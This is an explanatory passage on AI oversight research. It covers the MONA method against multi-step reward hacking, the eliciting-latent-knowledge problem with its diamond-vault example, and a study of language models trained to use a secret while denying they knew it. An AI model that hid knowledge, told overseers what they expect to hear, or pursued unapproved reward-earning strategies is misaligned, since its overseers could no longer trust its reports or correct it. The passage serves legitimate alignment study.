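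Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a related training method, called MONA, in 2025. The overseer rates each step by how useful she expects it to be, and the system gets no credit for what happens later. In small test environments, this kept the system from learning multi-step strategies that earn reward but that the overseer wouldn't have approved. MONA also limits the system to steps whose value the overseer can foresee, so it wouldn't help Rosa's viral patients.

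To give a machine an instruction like Rosa's and check the result, we need to know what the machine believes, in terms we understand. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that humans watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might know this had happened, so its developers train a "reporter" to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal states. The reporter could learn to translate what the AI knows, or to predict what a human watching the camera would say. Both methods give the same answers whenever the humans judge correctly, so training on those cases may produce either.

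In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained language models to use a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it, then used several methods to recover the secrets. The researchers had chosen the secrets and could state each one in words. Their experiments didn't test the harder problem of eliciting knowledge that the judge has no words for.
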